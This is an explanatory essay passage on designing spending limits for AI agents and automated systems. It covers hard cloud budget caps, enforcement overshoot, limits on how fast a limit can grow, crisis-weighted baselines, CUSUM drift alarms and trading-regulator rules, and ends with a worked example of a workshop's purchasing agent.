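The stepwise baseline also depends on what "doing nothing" means. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car makes no difference compared with a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for it. Continuing to follow the road would be a better baseline, but a designer would then have to define the equivalent for every task.

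## Designs that hold up better, and what they cost

A company can keep a history-based limit and add other controls for the situations where it fails. Each added control deals with some failures but not others, and most cost money, take staff time or cause extra interruptions.

### Hard caps by default

An absolute ceiling caps the loss when a limit based on past behaviour has risen too far, but until recently many cloud customers could not set one. *The Sky's the Limit* (2023) notes that a budget on AWS could help customers catch abnormal spending but did not stop them from using the service.

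Willison (2026), in *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, argues that services which charge by usage should by default cut customers off at a set monthly amount, because coding agents make it easy to start programs that spend money. Customers could remove the cap by ticking a box to accept responsibility for the charges.

The main objection is that a cap can take a working business offline. *The Sky's the Limit* lists this as the first drawback, followed by the difficulty of finding the right limit. Willison expects most businesses and individuals to prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000, but that is a guess, and the answer depends on the customer. A hobby project loses almost nothing by going offline, while a shop that takes $50,000 a day loses $10,000 of sales in about five hours. But a default matters most to people who never change their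 settings, and a large shop is more likely to have staff who would, which favours Willison's proposal.

Google Cloud released hard caps as a preview in July and to all its direct customers in November. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, they cover the Gemini API, a platform for AI agents and two services for running programs. Each cap applies to one service in one project for a calendar month. A thief who uses a service without a cap can therefore keep spending, and charges for storage and other ongoing resources also continue. For some services, Google Cloud estimates spending at list prices, so a customer with a 20 per cent discount and a $1,000 cap would be cut off after $800 of real charges.

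AWS announced its own spend limits in September, initially for a limited number of customers. When a project reaches its limit, AWS stops everything in it, then permanently deletes its data if the owner does nothing for 90 days. AWS intends the limits mainly for experiments and learning, and for live services only where a brief pause is acceptable.

The lowest limit AWS accepts is $20 or a conservative estimate of the project's likely spending, whichever is greater. The estimate accounts for spending so far this month, the resources now running and the previous month's activity. This makes ordinary variation less likely to shut a project down, but it ties the limit to the past again. If an attacker runs up $5,000 on a project that normally costs $50 a month, the owner might be unable to set a limit below $5,000 the following month under the rule as AWS describes it.

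### Overshoot

A provider needs time to add up charges and act on them, so spending can pass the cap:

overshoot = spending rate × enforcement delay

Stephen and Babar give a ten-minute delay for Gemini API project caps, so spending $1,000 a minute would exceed a cap by $10,000. The accounting agent's loop spent more than $800 a minute, so it would have exceeded the cap by over $8,000. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* mentions a developer whose charges grew more slowly, by $200 in 20 minutes, which would have exceeded the cap by only $100.

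Google Cloud advises customers to set the cap slightly below the most they can afford. If the cap takes effect ten minutes late, that works when spending runs at $10 a minute but not at $1,000. At the higher rate, a company that can afford to lose $5,000 could set its cap at zero and still lose $10,000. It also needs a limit on the rate of spending. A limit of $50 a minute would keep the loss during the delay to at most $500.

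Checking the budget before every request removes most, but not all, of the delay. Cloudflare's *Spend limits* explains that AI Gateway records a request's cost only after the request has finished, so many requests running at once can briefly exceed the limit. If 200 requests costing $3 each start just before the budget runs out, they exceed it by nearly $600. A designer could prevent this by setting aside each request's highest possible cost when it starts and returning whatever it doesn't use. This would cause some false stops, because money set aside for one request is unavailable to the others.

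### Limiting how fast a limit can rise

The designer can also limit how fast the limit rises. For example, the purchasing agent's $200 limit could rise automatically by at most 20 per cent a month, and a named person would have to approve any larger increase. An agent that spent its full limit every day would take 13 months to raise it tenfold, compared with less than two weeks under the percentile cap alone. By contrast, a single tier upgrade on the Gemini API can raise the cap tenfold.

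A limit that grows by 20 per cent a month still increases almost ninefold in a year, so the absolute ceiling remains necessary. If the workshop's need triples to $300 a day, automatic increases would take three months to allow it, so a growth cap works only if someone is available to approve genuine increases in need quickly.

Small changes can add up even when people make them. ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, warns in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that a series of minor recalibrations can amount to a material change that nobody has tested. A company can guard against this by comparing each proposed limit with the last one that someone reviewed in full, as well as with last month's.

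Approved increases should also expire, unlike the opioid threshold that Cardinal Health left in place for almost three years. Trading firms have had the same problem. In its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA, which oversees US brokers, criticises firms that raised credit limits during the day without approval or a written reason, or did not make sure that temporary increases were reversed. It recommends checking any automatic system meant to do this.

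When a Google Cloud customer lifts a cap by hand, the cap does not trigger again that month unless the customer also sets a higher amount. Someone who lifts a cap on 2 November to finish one job may have no cap for the next four weeks. A safer design would have the customer enter how much more the job needs and raise the cap by that amount.

### A baseline the agent cannot move

Upward drift and baseline inflation both depend on the agent's own record, so taking the baseline from elsewhere, such as similar customers or a market price, makes both much harder to bring about. H.D. Smith, for example, based its limit for Tug Valley Pharmacy on pharmacies of similar size. The choice of outside reference also matters, as the exchanges found when Amendment 10 replaced the midpoint of early quotes with the previous day's close.

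FINRA recommends a similar approach for programs that split one large order into many small ones. If the firm compares the price of each small order with the latest market price, the large order's own effect on the market moves the baseline. FINRA suggests using the price at the time of the first small order instead, which shows how far the whole series has moved the market. It also suggests limits based on a stock's average daily volume. An order for 10,000 shares is 0.2% of a day's trading if the usual volume is five million shares, but half a day's trading if it is 20,000.

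An outside baseline can also adapt to a regime change immediately. Suppose the designer multiplies the purchasing agent's $200 limit by the number of workshops and by an index of suppliers' prices. When the second workshop opens and prices rise by half, the limit becomes 200 × 2 × 1.5, or $600, on the same day. The agent needs $240 to $300, so it can keep buying.

This works only for causes the designer thought of. A large new customer would raise the workshop's need without changing either number. Comparison with peers also fails when a customer is unusual, such as a pharmacy that specialises in treating addiction, or when everyone's behaviour shifts together. Outside data can also be missing when it is needed, so FINRA advises firms to have a substitute ready, such as the last sale or the previous close.

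### Keeping a crisis in the record

When a window covers only calm months, the designer can add data from an earlier crisis. European clearing houses have had rules of this kind since 2013. A clearing house stands between the buyer and seller of a financial contract and collects a deposit, called margin, to cover its losses if one of them defaults. Like value at risk, margin depends on past price movements, so it is low in calm markets and jumps in a crisis, when the clearing house's members find it hardest to raise cash.

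ESMA's *Review of the RTS with respect to the procyclicality of CCP margin* (2023) describes three remedies. Each clearing house must use at least one of them:

- add at least 25 per cent to the calculated margin, and let this buffer absorb increases when margin is rising sharply
- give stressed data a weight of at least 25 per cent
- never charge less than a calculation based on ten years of volatility would require

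Suppose the calculated margin on a contract is $100 in calm markets and $300 in a crisis, and that the ten-year calculation gives $140.

| Method | Calm | Crisis | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $300 | $200 |
| 25% buffer, released in the crisis | $125 | $300 | $175 |
| 25% buffer, not released | $125 | $375 | $250 |
| 25% weight on stressed data | $150 | $300 | $150 |
| Ten-year floor | $140 | $300 | $160 |

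Members pay more in calm times so that their payments jump less later. If the clearing house fails to release the buffer, payments jump more than they would have with no buffer.

The rules had their first severe test in March and April 2020. No EU clearing house had to start default procedures, but margin still surged, and ESMA found that clearing houses applied the rules in very different ways. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, energy prices and volatility rose together, which ESMA says appears to be the worst case for sudden margin increases. Some increases were larger than the 25 per cent buffer, so it ran out early. Commodity traders and other non-financial companies came under particular pressure because they could not easily borrow cash.

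The clearing houses therefore remained sound, but the remedies did not prevent large demands for cash. The demands might have been larger without the remedies. ESMA tested larger buffers on 12 simple portfolios covering shares, bonds, interest rates, metals, currencies and energy. Larger buffers reduced shortfalls but raised both average and peak margin, and the added benefit shrank as buffers became very large. The tests used hindsight to release each buffer at the best moment, which no clearing house can do.

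ESMA proposed keeping 25 per cent as a minimum and requiring each clearing house to justify the size it chooses. It also wanted stressed data added to the ten-year window, because ten years of data alone tend to reflect average volatility and give too low a floor. Lengthening the window could make this worse, because more calm years would reduce the weight of the crises.

ESMA rejected "speed limits" on margin increases because they could stop a clearing house from collecting enough to cover its risks. That objection does not apply to a cap on how fast the purchasing agent's limit can grow, because raising that limit weakens protection, whereas a rise in margin or value at risk strengthens it.

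By contrast, adding past busy periods to an agent's record loosens its limit. If the purchasing agent's ordinary limit is $200 a day and its limit in the busiest past season was $600, weighting them at 75 and 25 per cent gives a new limit of $300. The agent can then meet a sudden need for $300 a day, but on a normal day, when it needs only $100, a fault can waste $200 instead of $100.

### Detecting that conditions have changed

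A designer can keep the limit as it is and add a test that shows when the past data no longer apply. A common one is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It adds up how far recent values lie above the old mean:

S(t) = the larger of 0 and S(t−1) + x(t) − mean − k

Here x(t) is today's value and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. S starts at zero, and the alarm goes off when S exceeds a chosen level h. Designers often set k to half the size of the change they want to detect.

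Suppose the purchasing agent's daily spending has a mean of $90 and a standard deviation of $7, and the designer wants to detect a rise of $7. The allowance k is then $3.50. If spending rises to $97, S grows by an average of $3.50 a day and passes an alarm level of $28 after about eight days. The last day S was zero gives a rough date for the change.

A higher alarm level produces fewer false alarms but delays detection of a real change. The table is based on the assumption that values are independent and follow a bell curve.

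| Alarm level h | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a $7 rise |
|---|---|---|
| $21 | About 120 days | 6 days |
| $28 | About 340 days | 8 days |
| $35 | About 930 days | 10 days |

An alarm triggered by any single day more than three standard deviations above the mean would give a false alarm about once every 740 days, but take an average of 44 days to detect the same rise. CUSUM is much faster because it adds up evidence from days that look normal on their own. With the mean fixed, it also catches upward drift that a rolling baseline would absorb. A second sum for low values would show when the agent needs less than before and its limit has become too loose.

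These figures are optimistic for a new agent, because a mean estimated from 30 days is typically off by about $1.30. If the true mean is that much higher than the estimate, an alarm level of $28 gives a false alarm every 110 days instead of every 340. Occasional very expensive days would cause more false alarms.

A surge in legitimate need and a fault both raise spending, and CUSUM cannot tell them apart, so someone has to investigate each alarm. During the investigation, the designer can stop the rolling baseline from rising. If the change is legitimate, the window can restart from the estimated date of the change, so that older data no longer hold the limit down.

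Google has added a related alert for cloud customers, described in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026). The alert compares a project's daily AI costs with a seasonal baseline built from the project's own history, and lists the three billing items that contributed most to a jump. Nambi recommends using the alerts to decide which services need a hard cap. The list should make it quicker to find the cause, but a slow rise in costs may also raise the baseline and so not trigger an alert.

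### Slowing down before stopping

A staged response does less harm when the limit is wrong. AWS offers three optional stages before its hard limit. About seven days before a project is expected to reach the limit, AWS stops new resources from starting. About five days before, it pauses idle resources, and about four days before, it pauses the most expensive resources.

The stages depend on a forecast several days ahead, so they suit steady growth, but a loop that spends $50,000 in an hour could go straight to the final limit. "Pausing" can also be destructive. For some customized AI models, AWS can stop the charges only by deleting the trained weights, so the customer must train the model again.

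Cloudflare's fallback to a cheaper model is a gentler stage. A loop can continue on the cheaper model at a lower price, so the fallback needs a budget too. Customers can also give each agent its own budget, so that one runaway agent does not use up the others' money.

Asking a person is the most flexible stage because the person can use information outside the spending record. It is also slow, and people stop checking carefully when they receive too many requests, as Anthropic's test with dangerous commands showed. ESMA recommends making traders take an active step to override a warning, such as entering the order again. FINRA recommends that staff write down why they released an order and that a supervisor review those reasons separately. Both measures make careless approval harder but also slow each approval, so they suit a limit that triggers rarely.

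### What trading regulators require

Trading firms have used automatic limits for much longer than users of AI agents have, and regulators have written detailed rules for these limits. In the US, the SEC's market access rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to control the risks of that access, including with limits on credit, capital, and mistaken or duplicate orders.

EU rules require firms to limit five things for every instrument they trade by algorithm: the price, value and volume of an order, the number of messages, and how often a strategy can repeat itself automatically. When a program splits a large order, the firm must also check the running total in case the program gets into a loop. The limits on messages and repetition would suit an AI agent stuck in a loop.

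| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | The firm, which may not leave them to an exchange or vendor | The firm's trading, risk and compliance staff together |
| Who can change them | Staff with prior approval and a written reason | Not traders alone; risk and compliance staff take part in changing hard limits |
| When the firm reviews them | At least once a year | Regularly, with tests after a major change in market conditions |

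ESMA's non-binding guidance says that a block is not a hard block if a trader or trading desk can override it, and that traders should not get round a hard block by splitting an order into smaller pieces. ESMA expects firms to count how often each limit triggers and to use those counts when they recalibrate the limits. A limit is probably too tight if it triggers every day, and may be too loose to have any effect if it has not triggered for years.

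These rules still take past behaviour into account. ESMA requires firms to consider market volatility and liquidity when setting limits, and FINRA criticises firms that ignore historical liquidity. But both also consider the firm's business and the risk it can bear, so a record of large orders is not enough to justify a high limit.

Inspections suggest that firms find it easier to install limits than to maintain them. ESMA and national regulators examined these controls in 2024, after a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. Most firms had them, but practices differed and were not always robust. *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), covered ten trading firms. All had adequate controls on orders before they went out, but in some cases it was unclear who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff did not understand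 them well. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) reports that the regulator required two firms to attest to their progress.

The FCA also praised firms that tested their algorithms on periods of market stress and quickly added new crises to the test data. A company could test an agent's limits the same way, by replaying its busiest week and worst known fault before changing a setting. None of these inspections compared losses at firms with good and bad practices, so they show where firms tend to neglect limits but not how much money better upkeep saves.

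### The purchasing agent under a combined design

Suppose the workshop's owner combines several of these controls:

- The agent can spend $200 a day, calculated as before. Any purchase above that waits for the manager.
- The limit can rise automatically by at most 20 per cent in 30 days, and any increase the manager approves expires after 14 days.
- The agent can place at most ten orders an hour.
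- Nobody but the owner can change the absolute ceiling of $1,000 a day.
- A CUSUM alarm uses a mean of $90, an allowance of $3.50 and an alarm level of $28.

On Monday, a large new customer raises the workshop's legitimate need to $300 a day. The agent spends $200, and its next purchase waits for the manager's approval. The manager knows about the customer and approves a limit of $600. If the manager answers within an hour, the workshop loses at most an hour. If the manager is away until Tuesday, $100 of supplies arrive a day late. The CUSUM alarm also alerts the owner on Monday evening.

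Two weeks later, the increase expires. If the customer has gone, the limit falls to $240 or less. Under the percentile cap alone, two busy days would have kept it at $600 for 29 days. If the customer has stayed, the manager can renew the increase, or the owner can restart the window from that Monday, which makes $600 the regular limit. The surge caused the workshop one short delay and took a few minutes of two people's time.

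Suppose a fault makes the agent order the same $15 box of screws every ten seconds from 9 a.m., before it has bought anything else. Within two minutes it has placed ten orders, worth $150, and the rate limit stops it. At 10 a.m. it orders three more boxes, bringing the total to $195. A fourteenth box would take the total past $200, so the order waits for the manager, who should see that something is wrong.

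If the manager approves a limit of $600 out of habit, the agent reaches it just after noon. Further careless approvals could raise the day's loss to $1,000 but no higher. The rate limit gives people time to notice, and it also protects the workshop if the ordering system records purchases late. With a ten-minute delay, the agent could order at most ten more boxes, worth $150, before the system stopped it, compared with 60 boxes, worth $900, if there were no rate limit.

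The CUSUM alarm has to catch slower faults. If the agent starts wasting $9 a day, its total stays far below $200, but the alarm goes off after about six days. If it wastes only $2 a day, the alarm takes about two months on average, by which time the workshop has lost around $130. The owner could lower the alarm level to catch this sooner, but investigating the extra false alarms might cost more than the waste.

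None of these controls would stop the agent from spending its usual $90 a day with a fraudulent supplier. The workshop needs a list of approved suppliers to prevent that.
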